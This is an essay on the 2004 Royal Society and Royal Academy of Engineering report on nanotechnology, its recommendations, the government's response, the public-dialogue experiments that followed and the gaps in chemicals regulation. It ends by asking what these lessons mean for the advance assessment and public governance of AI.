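# The 2004 Royal Society nanotechnology report as a model for assessing AI in advance

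## Why the report was commissioned, what it said and how it was received

On 29 July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, the UK's national academies of science and of engineering, published "Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties". The British government had asked for the study a year earlier, when nanotechnology consisted mostly of laboratory work and forecasts, though a few products such as sunscreens were already on sale. Ministers wanted to know how the technology might affect health, the environment and society, and whether existing law was adequate. Studying a technology's likely effects, and how to govern them, before most of them occur is called anticipatory assessment. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts governments in a similar position. Three ideas in the 2004 report make it a possible model for them: public dialogue before decisions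 are final, a search for gaps in existing regulation, and a way of judging dangers for which there is little evidence.

Nanotechnology means making and using structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The upper limit is usually 100 nanometres, about an eight-hundredth of the width of a human hair. Materials behave differently at this scale for two reasons. First, they have more surface area relative to their volume, so more of their atoms sit where chemical reactions happen. Cutting a one-centimetre cube into cubes ten nanometres across increases the total surface from 6 square centimetres to 600 square metres. Second, when a particle is small enough to confine its electrons, quantum mechanics makes the energies they can have depend partly on the particle's size, which can change its colour, conductivity or magnetism. *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), a review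 by the government's senior science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, gives the example of gold, which is almost inert in a ring but an effective catalyst as a nanoparticle. Such changes make the materials useful, but they also mean that safety data for the ordinary substance may not hold for the nanoparticle.

### The commission and the inquiry

Ministers commissioned the study in June 2003 under several pressures. That January, the Better Regulation Task Force, which advised the government on the quality of its rules, had urged it to let the public debate the risks of nanotechnology and to be open about uncertainties. Some environmental groups wanted a moratorium until the technology had been shown to be safe. Newspapers were also writing about "grey goo", the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines run out of control and consume all available matter. Ryan (2004),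 in *Nanotechnology*, recalled the banner headlines that followed remarks by the Prince of Wales. Officials and scientists also wanted to avoid repeating the British dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops.

Thomas (2004) gave a less flattering explanation in *Nanotech report raises red flags*, an article for a campaigning website. According to Thomas, the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had already declared that nanotechnology raised no societal issues, and turned to the academies to "park" the controversy. Thomas was guessing at the motive, but the Royal Society had defended GM foods, so critics had some reason to expect a reassuring report.

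In six terms of reference, the government asked the academies to define nanoscience and nanotechnology, summarise the state of knowledge, identify current applications, look ahead to future ones with rough dates, identify the health, safety, environmental, ethical and social implications or uncertainties, and point out where new regulation might need consideration. Ann Dowling, a professor of mechanical engineering at Cambridge, chaired the working group. Most of its members were scientists and engineers, but it also included the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the social scientist Nick Pidgeon, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt and Deirdre Hutton of the National Consumer Council.

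Ministers chose the questions the inquiry would address but had no part in writing the report. The group called for written evidence, held hearings and workshops, commissioned a survey of public opinion and published the evidence online as it came in. Outsiders could therefore read the evidence before the conclusions appeared, which was useful because many people expected the inquiry to be a whitewash.

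### From a broad remit to one hazard

The terms of reference covered everything from computer chips to medicine, but the recommendations were much narrower. Of the 21 recommendations, numbers 3 to 15 dealt with safety, regulation and measurement. Most of those concerned free nanoparticles, which are manufactured particles of roughly 100 nanometres or less that are not embedded in a material. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the web page announcing the report, described nanoparticles as "one small area of nanotechnologies".

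Anthony Seaton, a physician in the working group, explained the focus on this hazard in *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), the Responsible Nano Forum's collection of views on the report five years later. Seaton wrote that members had to "rack our brains as to possible hazards". The physicists could deal with grey goo from first principles, but nobody understood how small particles interact with living cells well enough to do the same for toxicity. So the group looked for familiar materials that resembled the new ones. It compared carbon nanotubes, which are long, thin cylinders of carbon, to asbestos, and the rounder particles to polluted air. Both comparisons pointed to something that people could breathe in and a laboratory could test.

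The table sets out what the group asked for and what the Council for Science and Technology found in 2007.

| Recommendations | What the working group wanted | Position in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: industrial uses | Assessment of products over their whole life, from manufacture to disposal, and research on how to do it | Very few assessments, little progress on methods |
| 3–7: health and environment | A research centre; as little release of free nanoparticles as possible, and none to clean up polluted land or water until research had shown it was worth the risk; published safety data | No centre; industry holding back from clean-up uses; three organisations in a voluntary reporting scheme |
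| 8–14: regulation | A check of existing rules by every relevant regulator; nanoparticles treated as new chemicals; safety assessment and labelling of consumer products | Reviews complete, several gaps still open |
| 15: measurement | Better instruments and agreed standards | Strong progress |
| 16–17: social and ethical issues | Research, and ethics training for scientists | Some projects under a wider research programme |
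| 18–19: dialogue | Further study of public attitudes and properly funded public dialogue | Several projects, weak links to policy |
| 20: follow-up | Independent reviews after two and five years | First review complete, second due in 2010 |
| 21: emerging technologies | A standing group to spot problems early | A Horizon Scanning Centre instead |

The narrower focus gave regulators something definite to act on, but it also left gaps. Within a month, Thomas saw that the report contained nothing on patents and corporate control of materials, and covered military uses, surveillance and human enhancement only briefly. One author told Thomas that "all the problems of industrial capitalism" lay outside the remit. That reply is partly fair, but the fifth term of reference did mention societal implications, and the group could have read it more broadly.

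Campaigners were nonetheless surprised at how much they had got from the report. Thomas wrote that the minister's plan had backfired, and Corporate Watch, a group critical of big business, wrote that scientific bodies of this standing had never before called for care over nanotechnology. Thomas read the demand for safety assessment before sale as, in effect, a moratorium on new consumer products containing nanoparticles. Ryan, a member of the working group, wrote in the same month that the group had found no justification for a moratorium on research, and described its advice as "cautious and pragmatic". The two readings are compatible, because one concerns sales and the other research.

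### The government's answer

Lord Sainsbury announced the government's response on 25 February 2005. Its wording was favourable. The government accepted that people should limit their exposure to free nanoparticles until more was known, agreed that a scientific committee should assess nanoparticle ingredients before they went into consumer products, and promised the reviews after two and five years. It chose voluntary over compulsory reporting of safety data. The Royal Society recorded that an outline programme of public dialogue followed that August.

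The government's most important refusal was over recommendation 3, which called for an interdisciplinary centre to study the toxicity of nanoparticles and their behaviour in the environment. The academies wanted the government to spend at least £5–6 million a year on such research for ten years. Ministers promised "an immediate programme of research" but declined to fund a centre, and said a coordination group of officials and research councils would set priorities. In *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the Sheffield physicist Richard Jones wrote that he found "very little in the way of actual action" in the government's response. The government "had the chance to nail this, and they haven't taken it", he told Peplow (2005), in *Britain balks at funding safety research*.

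By October 2006 the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had reached much the same view, and their *Response to CST two-year review of progress on Government actions* (2006) expressed "disappointment and concern". The Council for Science and Technology, to which the government had given the two-year review, reported in March 2007 that the government had spent about £13 million over five years on studying the risks and wider implications of nanotechnologies. Almost £10 million of it went on measurement techniques, leaving some £3 million for toxicology, health and the environment, or around £600,000 a year, a tenth of what the academies had wanted. The trade department was spending £90 million over six years on bringing nanotechnologies to market.

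Part of that five-year period fell before the government had promised anything, so the comparison is a little harsh. The council attributed the shortfall to how the research was funded. The coordination group had drawn up 19 research priorities but had no money to award, so it depended on scientists applying to the research councils for competitive grants. The research councils reward original work, and basic toxicology is often routine, so it tends to lose such competitions. The council thought this was right, but it meant that necessary work was not done even though nobody had behaved badly. The council wrote that safe development "should not depend on whether an academic wins a highly competitive research grant."

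The council agreed with ministers in rejecting a moratorium, but argued that their precautionary policy made sense only alongside a substantial research programme. The policy was meant to limit exposure until scientists knew more, so without the research it had no obvious end.

The review was not wholly detached, because its subgroup of eight included Mark Welland, who had served on the 2004 working group, and Ken Donaldson, an Edinburgh toxicologist whose field stood to gain from new funding. The spending figures, however, came from the government's own answer to a parliamentary question. Alongside its criticism, the council praised the workplace safety regulator, British leadership on international standards, and industry's agreement not to use nanoparticles to clean up polluted land.

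Recommendation 20 was thus half fulfilled. The council planned the second review for 2010. In mid-2009 David Santillo of Greenpeace did not know when it would happen, and it is unclear whether it did.

Recommendation 21 was carried out less fully than the official record suggests. The working group had asked the government's chief scientific adviser to bring together a wide range of stakeholders to examine all emerging technologies and warn of health, social, ethical or regulatory problems as early as possible. In March 2005 the government opened the Horizon Scanning Centre, a unit inside the trade department that looked up to 50 years ahead and answered to the chief scientific adviser, among others. The centre supplied forecasts to officials, but it was not a panel on which a trade union or consumer group could raise an alarm. The council concluded that ministers had kept the commitments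 they made in response to the recommendation, but its remit excluded the question of whether those commitments were the right ones.

No single British body does that job today. The Government Office for Science still does the horizon scanning, which means routinely monitoring emerging technologies for issues that may need government action. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee set up around 2020, came closer because it advised ministers on the rules that new technologies might need. But it was meant to help those technologies reach the market quickly as well as safely, and it had no seats reserved for public-interest groups. In October 2024 the government announced that a new Regulatory Innovation Office would take over the council's functions.

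### Verdicts after five years

The 2009 collection had 28 contributors, from Greenpeace to the nanotechnology industry. Its title came from Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had led American government research on nanotechnology and health and had sent comments to the working group. Maynard admired the 2004 report and thought it had prompted a great deal of activity around the world, but he complained that people had stopped reading it. They treated it as "a landmark, but not a beacon", and kept holding workshops that showed a "disturbingly pre-2004 understanding of the issues".

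There was evidence for this. The UK Government had just promised another round of evidence-gathering in its reply to a separate inquiry by the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. An exasperated contributor from industry listed eight earlier reports and consultations, and suggested that somebody read them all, reread the 2004 report "and then do something about it". Santillo went through the 21 recommendations one at a time and, on safety assessment of consumer products, wrote "IF ONLY!" Maynard also pointed to 45 sites around the world where people were releasing nanoparticles to clean soil and groundwater, against the working group's advice. This example is weaker as a criticism of Britain, because two years earlier the Environment Agency knew of no such sites in the UK.

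Seaton asked what would have happened without the report. In 2003 campaigners and developers had been preparing for a fight like the one over GM. After the report came out, most people accepted it, anxiety fell and development went ahead. Seaton had also been less keen than colleagues on the large research budget. A panel on one subject will always ask for money for it, and a medical funder had to weigh a theoretical risk from nanoparticles against pandemics, alcohol and an ageing population. Research had started anyway, some of it with European funds. Seaton and others formed a consortium without dedicated funding, and its Edinburgh researchers confirmed that some carbon nanotubes have asbestos-like properties.

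Seaton was judging the work of a group he belonged to, and his claim about the fight is hard to test. Maynard noted that public awareness of nanotechnology was still low in 2009, and people seldom campaign against something they have not heard of. Seaton and Maynard can both be right, since Seaton was looking at the conflict that never came and Maynard at the recommendations that nobody carried out. The lack of conflict may even have helped to cause the inaction, because a government has less reason to pay for toxicology when the public is not angry.

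Jones thought the failure to invest early had damaged public discussion as well as the science. Because the toxicity question stayed open, it dominated the discussion and crowded out the technology's longer-term consequences. The delay therefore made the report's narrow focus even narrower. Jones still expected the report to endure as a model of how to set up a constructive debate on a controversial science. One of several reasons Jones gave for its importance was that it had accepted the case for involving the public "upstream", before the technology had any major impact on society.

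## Public dialogue before the main decisions are made

Upstream engagement means holding a public dialogue while the main decisions about a technology are still open. The term compares a technology's development to a river, with research near the source and finished products near the mouth. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement “upstream”?*, list three reasons why the working group thought nanotechnology was still upstream in 2004. Governments and companies had not yet made many of the funding decisions that would set its direction. Its more radical effects were hypothetical. And most people had no settled opinion of it, because it was not yet prominent in the British media.

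Ordinary consultation usually comes later, when officials ask for comments on a proposal they have already drafted. Upstream engagement also differs from educating the public. From the mid-1980s British scientific bodies had promoted "public understanding of science", on the assumption that people distrusted science because they knew too little about it. Social scientists called this the deficit model and thought it was mistaken. In Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, Richard Jones summarised their objection that people may be worried about the institutions that will run a technology rather than about technical matters. More facts about nanoparticles would not address that worry. In a dialogue, scientists and officials have to listen as well as explain, and be willing to change their plans.

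The working group took three arguments for dialogue from Daniel Fiorino, an American policy scholar. The normative argument is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. The instrumental argument is that dialogue makes decisions more legitimate, and so increases trust in those who make them. The substantive argument is that dialogue leads to better decisions, because outsiders raise questions that experts overlook. Each argument implies a different test of success. A dialogue that reduces trust has failed on the instrumental argument, but it may still have improved the decision.

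The group also set five conditions for public dialogue. It should begin early enough to influence decisions, and it should have clear objectives. Its sponsor should commit to taking account of the results. Organisers should link it to other assessments of the technology, and both the dialogue and its evaluation should have proper funding.

### What people thought in 2004

The group commissioned a survey of 1,005 people, of whom 29% had heard of nanotechnology. Among those who could define it, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse. These figures offer limited reassurance because they describe at most about 290 people, who probably followed science more closely than most.

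The group also held two workshops with 50 participants, who learned what nanotechnology was, discussed scenarios and put questions to a scientist. Their views were more mixed, as they liked the possible benefits but worried about long-term risks and about who would control the technology. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon give the workshops more weight because the participants had time to discuss the subject, but admit that the choice of method may determine the findings.

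Later research supports this. *Engaging Nanotechnologies* (Macnaghten, 2009) describes five focus groups in London and Manchester that met twice in 2005, a week apart. Their members knew almost nothing about nanotechnology at first. They were then surprised at how much money was going into the field and enthusiastic about its medical uses, but they ended up uneasy and pessimistic about whether anyone could govern it for the common good. Macnaghten suspected that people in surveys were mostly reacting to the word "technology". His groups were not typical either, since their members were already active in community or political issues. Still, their reactions are evidence against the expectation that more information will produce more support.

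The precedent people had in mind was GM Nation?, a national debate on GM crops that the government sponsored in 2003 for £650,000. By then companies had developed the crops, and supporters and opponents had been arguing about them for years. According to Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, the debate fell short of its objectives partly because of organisational, financial and political constraints, and partly because many participants in the open events had already made up their minds.

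An earlier start might have helped with the second problem, but starting early is not enough. In 1994 Britain held a consensus conference on plant biotechnology, where a lay panel questioned experts and wrote a report. Imports of GM soya still set off a public controversy two years later.

### How the inquiry itself looked to outsiders

Between August 2004 and January 2005, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people with an interest in the debate, including nanoscientists, campaigners, officials and academics who study science and society. Pidgeon had sat on the working group, so the evaluation was not independent, but the interviewees were anonymous and some were blunt.

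Several people who had expected a whitewash changed their minds when they learned who was on the panel. The inquiry also drew in the National Consumer Council, which had not looked at nanotechnology before, and Friends of the Earth, which had not been deeply involved. Many interviewees therefore saw the inquiry itself as an example of upstream engagement.

They broadly supported the call for more dialogue, but for different reasons. Some hoped that the public would influence what scientists worked on. Others wanted to "get in first" and correct misconceptions before science fiction shaped people's views. One official feared that the media would report any dialogue in an alarmist way. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon doubted that one exercise could both open research to public scrutiny and shape public opinion in its favour, and they thought GM Nation? had suffered from similarly incompatible aims.

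### What Britain tried next

NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury, met in Halifax, West Yorkshire, in June and July 2005. Doug Parr of Greenpeace and Mark Welland of Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre came up with the idea, and a team from Newcastle University ran the sessions. Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday (2007), in *Democratic technologies?*, a study of six such projects, report that the jury had 16 local residents and cost £45,000 in cash. Singh, in *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement*, says 25 were recruited. The jurors first spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime, a subject they had chosen themselves. They then spent ten sessions on nanotechnology and heard six witnesses.

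Their unanimous recommendations were moderate. They wanted plain-English labels on all manufactured nanoparticles and safety tests that treated each as a new substance, which was close to what the working group had already proposed. They also wanted more openness about public spending on nanotechnology, with the money going towards long-term problems such as health and the environment. A more radical idea was that public juries should examine privately funded research at the outset and consider the ethical, social and environmental effects of its likely products.

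According to Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*, Parr was slightly disappointed because he thought the recommendations did not reflect the richness of the discussions. Pidgeon's evaluation had praised the jury's direct link to government. In September 2005 the trade department promised to respond "in the short term", but when Singh, a research associate on the jury, later wrote about it, the department had neither replied nor explained why.

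Singh also complained that the organisers chose the witnesses in the second half, whereas the jurors had helped to find them in the first. Another complaint was that most of the scientists and policymakers listened only to the discussions of nanotechnology, although the jurors considered crime, drugs and education more urgent. Singh argued that holding public dialogue earlier does not help if the process is flawed.

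The Nanodialogues, which the think tank Demos and Lancaster University ran from 2005, cost £210,000 and consisted of four experiments.

| Partner | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Environment Agency | 13 residents of east London, in three workshops | Cleaning up contaminated land with nanoparticles |
| Two research councils | Members of the public, scientists and council staff, in three workshops | The public's role in research council decisions |
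| Practical Action, a development charity | Policymakers, politicians and representatives of two communities, over three days in Zimbabwe | Nanotechnology and clean drinking water |
| Unilever | Four focus groups in Newcastle and London | Hair products, oral care and food |

The east London residents took their recommendations to the environment department, and the two research councils wrote a joint response to the project. But the organisers had not tied the experiments to particular decisions. The Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology* describes the project's purpose as testing whether upstream engagement was useful. Gavelin and colleagues explain that the recommendations from the first two experiments were mainly meant to summarise the discussion and give participants some ownership of it, not to give decision-makers something to use. It would be unfair to call the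 project a failure for not changing policy, but £210,000 was a lot to spend on a trial.

The next exercise was tied to a funding decision. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main British funder of nanotechnology research, had £15 million for work on medicine and healthcare and needed to narrow the range of applications it would fund. It first consulted academics, doctors and industry, who helped to list six possible applications. It then commissioned workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, each with 22 members of the public, who met twice. Council staff attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

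Participants most wanted nanotechnology for the prevention and early diagnosis of disease, because an early warning would let them change how they lived. Better targeting of drugs came second. They had the greatest misgivings about "theranostics", devices that would diagnose a condition and then release the treatment automatically. Jones wrote in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Soft Machines, 2008) that they consistently preferred technologies that gave people more control over their own health. The participants were not especially cautious, and thought that too much care could make the field stagnate.

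The council's expert advisers recommended the two applications that the public ranked highest, and the call for proposals followed their advice. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, presented this as the first case of its kind. The council objected to the headline. Its senior manager for nanotechnology, Liam Blackwell, replied that the dialogue was one of several influences on a single call, and that scientists could still apply for money to study theranostics in the usual way.

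The public probably made a difference, though nobody knows what the advisers would have chosen without the workshops. Jones, who advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, told Corbyn that scientists had been "really excited" about theranostics. He knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined funding.

The council succeeded where the jury's organisers had failed because it controlled the money and asked the public before deciding how to spend it. This also made the discussion narrower. Participants could rank six uses of nanotechnology in medicine, but they could not move the £15 million to youth services, which the Halifax jurors might have preferred.

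### Objections to early dialogue

The best-known difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British technology scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about the effects to say which course is better. Later the effects become clear, but by then companies and governments have committed themselves and change is difficult or expensive. If this is right, an upstream dialogue takes place when there is least to discuss. Some of Macnaghten's participants felt this difficulty. One found nanotechnology hard to judge because it was "so huge", unlike a single thing such as cloning.

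Supporters reply that people do not need to know exactly what a technology will do to discuss who will own it, who will benefit and who will take responsibility if things go wrong. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon add that a wide range of participants may help to identify which technologies will be hard to control later because they are large, inflexible or slow to build. The healthcare workshops partly support this reply. Participants gave the council a usable answer even though the devices they discussed mostly did not exist, but they had six fairly concrete options to consider. The reply is much weaker for a general debate about "nanotechnology".

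A more cynical objection is that institutions use dialogue to win acceptance for what they already intend to do. Some people did see dialogue that way. A scientist on the working group told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that new technologies "need public acceptance otherwise they just won't take off". In its 2005 response, the government called dialogue "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies" and never used the word "upstream". A campaigner described the result as a deficit model of engagement, in which scientists talk with people instead of lecturing them but still expect them to agree. Singh noticed a university advertising for a public engagement officer to "undertake public relations on behalf of stem-cell researchers".

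A sponsor with selfish motives can still run a useful dialogue as long as the results can change something, which is why the working group's condition about commitment matters so much. Gavelin and colleagues proposed that, to enforce this condition, institutions should reply formally within a reasonable time and explain what they will and will not adopt and why. By that test, the research council did well and the trade department did badly. A formal reply does not guarantee that the public will have influence, but it makes it harder for institutions to ignore them quietly.

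Brigitte Nerlich, who studies how people talk about science, raised a different problem in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, a 2018 post on the blog Making Science Public. The public outcry that academics had expected over nanotechnology never came, "despite of (or because of)" all the engagement. If engagement prevented a second GM dispute, it was a great success, but if no dispute was coming, it was unnecessary. There is no way to tell which, because no one can observe how the British public would have reacted without it.

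There were some protests against nanotechnology, including one in Chicago where activists undressed in the window of a clothes shop to draw attention to its stain-resistant "nanopants". But there was nothing on the scale of the protests against GM, and the dialogues are unlikely to be the reason. A jury of 16 and an inquiry of 13 were too small and too little known to calm the country, and even Small Talk, a series of 20 public events on nanotechnology, reached only about 1,200 people. The comparison with GM may have been misleading from the start. Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006), in *Governing at the Nanoscale*, pointed out that GM is a particular kind of application, while nanotechnology is a label for many products and processes, which makes it harder to campaign against.

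Nerlich's point mainly weakens the instrumental argument, which had appealed most to British policymakers, and leaves the other two largely intact. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon had already doubted that avoiding controversy should be the aim, and thought that early dialogue might even widen disagreement, because people would be arguing about what kind of society they wanted. The healthcare decision is at least one piece of evidence for the substantive argument. There is also some evidence that dialogue affected scientists, though not enough to justify a national programme. When 12 of them spent a day at the Natural History Museum with 12 members of the focus groups, one scientist found that the public's worries about responsibility and control were "the same things I worry about when I'm not being a scientist".

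### Is AI still upstream?

Andrew Maynard, who complained in 2009 that people had stopped reading the 2004 report, thinks AI developers are neglecting the lessons of nanotechnology. He and his colleague Dudley argued this in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarised for The Conversation. In their account, people in nanotechnology feared a backlash like the one over GM, so they brought in a wide range of outsiders, including activists, educators and scholars from other fields. They say this led to partnerships and agreed standards that allowed the technology to thrive. They thought AI policy in 2023 was much more closed, with the White House mainly consulting the heads of AI companies and Senate hearings favouring technical experts. Maynard and Dudley argued that people who do not understand how AI works can often understand its implications, and that developers should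 involve them "early and often".

Their summary draws on nanotechnology in general, mostly on American programmes, and does not mention the 2004 report. Maynard helped to lead some of that American work, so he is partly judging his own record. The argument also has the weakness Nerlich identified, since nanotechnology might have thrived without the outsiders. Much of the engagement they praise was with organisations and specialists, so a government could follow their advice without asking a random group of citizens for their views.

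It may also be too late for such a dialogue about AI. By the working group's three standards, AI in late 2026 is no longer upstream in the way that nanotechnology was in 2004. Companies have already invested heavily in chips, data centres and models, and these investments will be hard to reverse. Some effects are still hypothetical, including the most serious dangers experts warn of, but others are already part of ordinary life, because people use AI at work, at school and at home. The public has also begun to form opinions. In 2018 Nerlich thought that awareness of AI was already quite high and that enthusiasts and pessimists were forming two camps. She suggested studying the stories people told about AI to anticipate their reactions, and added that it "might already be too late".

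It is too late for a single early debate on AI as a whole, and one held now would probably turn out as GM Nation? did, but many particular decisions are still open. A research council can still choose which uses of AI to fund, and a health service can still decide whether to let software change a patient's treatment without asking a doctor. The second question closely resembles the one about theranostics, where the public disliked handing over control and the scientists had not seen the problem. Jones predicted in 2008 that the same worry would arise with other technologies, such as autonomous cars.

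The harder problem is finding a sponsor that can make a commitment. The research council could promise to take account of the public's views because the money was its own to spend. Private companies make many of the most important decisions about AI, and a government-run dialogue does not bind them unless the government is prepared to legislate. The Nanodialogues are one precedent for involving a company directly, but not a very encouraging one. Unilever's researchers helped to write the scenarios for the focus groups, and the findings were still unpublished when Gavelin and colleagues completed their report. The Halifax jurors' idea of public juries at the start of privately funded research would suit AI better than a general debate. But the juries would have no force without either a legal requirement or a company willing to say in advance which of its plans a jury could change.

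## Finding the gaps in existing regulation

Because a citizens' jury can only ask for safety tests, the working group also examined the laws that could require them. It looked for regulatory gaps, where existing rules miss a hazard because their definitions or triggers do not cover it. Its best example came from chemicals law.

In 2004 a company's duties under European chemicals law depended on whether its substance was new, meaning that it had not been on the European market before September 1981, and on how much of it the company made or imported. Testing duties for a new substance began at 10 kilograms a year and grew with the quantity. Particle size did not affect these duties. Titanium dioxide, a familiar white pigment, counted as an existing substance, so a company that started making it as nanoparticles owed no new tests. Ann Dowling, the working group's chair, said that nanoparticles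 had different properties from the same chemical in larger form, but that "currently their production does not trigger additional testing" (Kalaugher, 2004, *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology*).

### Why kilograms were the wrong measure

Weight is a fair guide to exposure as long as the particles are about the same size. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface of π*d*² and a volume of π*d*³/6. Dividing surface by volume gives 6/*d*, so the surface area of a given mass of material is inversely proportional to the diameter of its particles. The number of particles grows much faster as they get smaller, because the volume of each one depends on the cube of its diameter.

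If a manufacturer switches from particles 2 micrometres across to particles 20 nanometres across, a hundredth of the diameter, the same mass has 100 times the surface area and a million times as many particles. Ten kilograms of the fine powder, the lowest legal threshold, has as much surface area as one tonne of the coarse powder and as many particles as 10,000 tonnes of it. The threshold is therefore 100 times too high for the fine powder if harm depends on the surface area in contact with living tissue, and a million times too high if harm depends on the number of particles.

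The arithmetic cannot show which measure matters or whether a particular material is harmful. In the Responsible Nano Forum's 2009 collection, Rob Aitken of the Institute of Occupational Medicine complained that scientists still lacked "basic information about relationships between dose and effect".

### Judging toxicity by analogy

With so little data on the new materials, the working group reasoned by analogy with asbestos and polluted air. Anthony Seaton wrote the part on asbestos. Asbestos fibres are dangerous largely because they are thin enough to breathe in, last for years in the body, and can be too long for macrophages, the immune cells that swallow foreign particles, to close around. The macrophages' repeated failure to swallow long fibres causes inflammation and can eventually lead to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Carbon nanotubes are also thin and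 durable, and some are long. If the analogy held, long nanotubes would be harmful and short ones much less so.

The model for rounder particles was air pollution, which includes particles of similar size from engines and fires. Doctors already knew that breathing in large numbers of these particles can damage the lungs and heart.

The analogies with asbestos and dirty air gave toxicologists something to test, but they directed attention to the lungs. Andrew Maynard noted in 2009 that the 2004 report had not predicted the widespread use of nanoscale silver, which manufacturers add to consumer products to kill bacteria. By then Seaton was worried that swallowed antibacterial nanoparticles might harm useful gut bacteria, a problem that neither analogy would have suggested.

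The Edinburgh toxicologist Ken Donaldson and his colleagues, including Seaton and Maynard, who had helped raise the question, published a test of the asbestos analogy in 2008. *Mesothelioma*, a review of research on asbestos and nanotubes, describes the design. The team injected mice with 50 micrograms of one of four kinds of nanotube (one short, one tangled and two long). Other mice received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or carbon black, a form of soot. The team injected the mice in the abdomen, whose lining is similar to that of the chest and easier to reach.

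The results fitted the prediction. According to *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells*, a later review, long nanotubes caused at least as much inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibres, while short fibres of either material did very little. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* puts the critical length at 15 to 20 micrometres, beyond which a macrophage cannot stretch around a fibre.

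This was evidence of inflammation, not cancer. As *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* points out, the study did not follow the mice long enough to see whether tumours would develop. A Japanese team had just reported mesothelioma in mice, but it used 60 times the dose and animals bred with only one working copy of a gene that suppresses tumours. Another group found no mesothelioma in rats after two years, but its nanotubes were less than a micrometre long, so the Edinburgh result would also have predicted no mesothelioma.

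Later work strengthened the link. *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma* reports that long nanotubes injected around the lungs of mice caused mesothelioma in 10–25% of them, compared with 9% for asbestos. In another experiment, researchers delivered nanotubes to rats' lungs through the windpipe, and 16% of the rats developed the cancer. But a regulator also needs to know how much a worker would have to inhale. In *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection*, between 40% and 100% of the rats in each nanotube group developed tumours. The researchers warned that their data "cannot be used for risk assessment" because they had not studied inhalation. The analogy with asbestos correctly suggested that some nanotubes can cause this cancer, but it could not show how likely that is in a factory.

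The Edinburgh experiment also raises a problem for legal definitions of nanomaterials. The nanotubes in one of the two long samples averaged 165 nanometres across, above the usual limit of 100. A rule based strictly on that limit would have excluded them, even though the mouse results made long fibres the obvious concern.

### The proposed remedy

The working group thought existing frameworks would be adequate, without a new regulator or a separate nanotechnology law, if the authorities changed the parts that ignored particle size. Under Recommendation 10, any chemical in the form of nanoparticles or nanotubes would have counted as a new substance, both under the rules then in force and under REACH, the chemicals regulation that the EU was negotiating to replace them. Under Recommendation 12, which covered consumer products, a scientific committee would assess nanoparticle ingredients before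 companies could use them, manufacturers would publish their testing methods, and ingredient lists would identify the nanoparticles. In Recommendation 8, the group asked every relevant regulator to review its own rules and publish the result.

Recommendation 10 called for only a small change, because the law already distinguished new substances from existing ones and the recommendation would have classed nanomaterials as new. Qasim Chaudhry, a government scientist, recalled that people had argued "again and again" that nanomaterials were the same as ordinary materials and needed no new tests. New-substance status would have settled that argument, but a new substance still had to reach a threshold quantity before any testing began.

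### What the regulators and the EU did

The reviews were the quickest part to arrive. The Council for Science and Technology listed them in 2007.

| Review | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | February 2006 | Rules satisfactory unless research revealed radically new properties |
| Environment department | March 2006 | Gaps in thresholds, exemptions, definitions and monitoring |
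| Food Standards Agency | March 2006 | No major gaps, but some uses might escape |
| Medicines regulator | September 2006 | Rules satisfactory unless research revealed new toxic effects |
| Overview for the trade department | December 2006 | Many possible gaps, mostly caused by missing information |

So most of the regulators found their own rules broadly adequate. Elen Stokes, Robert Lee and Lori Frater, from the Cardiff research centre that carried out the overview, later explained that this was less reassuring than it sounded, because the reviews had mostly covered whether a rule applied to nanomaterials, and seldom whether it would protect anyone. For example, a law can require an employer to control dangerous dust, but this is of little use if nobody can measure the dust or knows what level is safe.

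The council accepted much of this. It thought the main difficulty was applying existing rules without the necessary knowledge, and that new rules mattered less. The government's refusal to fund a research centre therefore weakened the regulatory recommendations too. Ministers had also been slow to act even where the gaps were plain. The council found that they had taken no significant action on the environment department's findings in the nine months before the overview appeared.

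The working group had described the gap while REACH was still under negotiation, so the EU had a chance to close it before adopting the law on 18 December 2006. REACH ended the old distinction between new and existing substances, but for most materials it took no account of particle size. It also widened the gap on quantity by requiring registration only from one tonne a year, a hundred times the old trigger for new substances.

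Thomas Swan, a chemicals company in County Durham, was making carbon nanotubes by the kilogram, which put it below the threshold for registration under REACH. It responsibly kept its nanotube waste in secure storage until the government could advise on disposal, but a less careful company making the same amount would also have been below the threshold. Frank Barry of the trade union Unite wanted the threshold lowered so that all nanomaterials would need registration. Larger producers could also avoid registering nanotubes as a separate substance by arguing, as the industry did, that they were rolled-up graphite. In 2009 David Santillo of Greenpeace described officials, companies and campaigners as still disagreeing about this.

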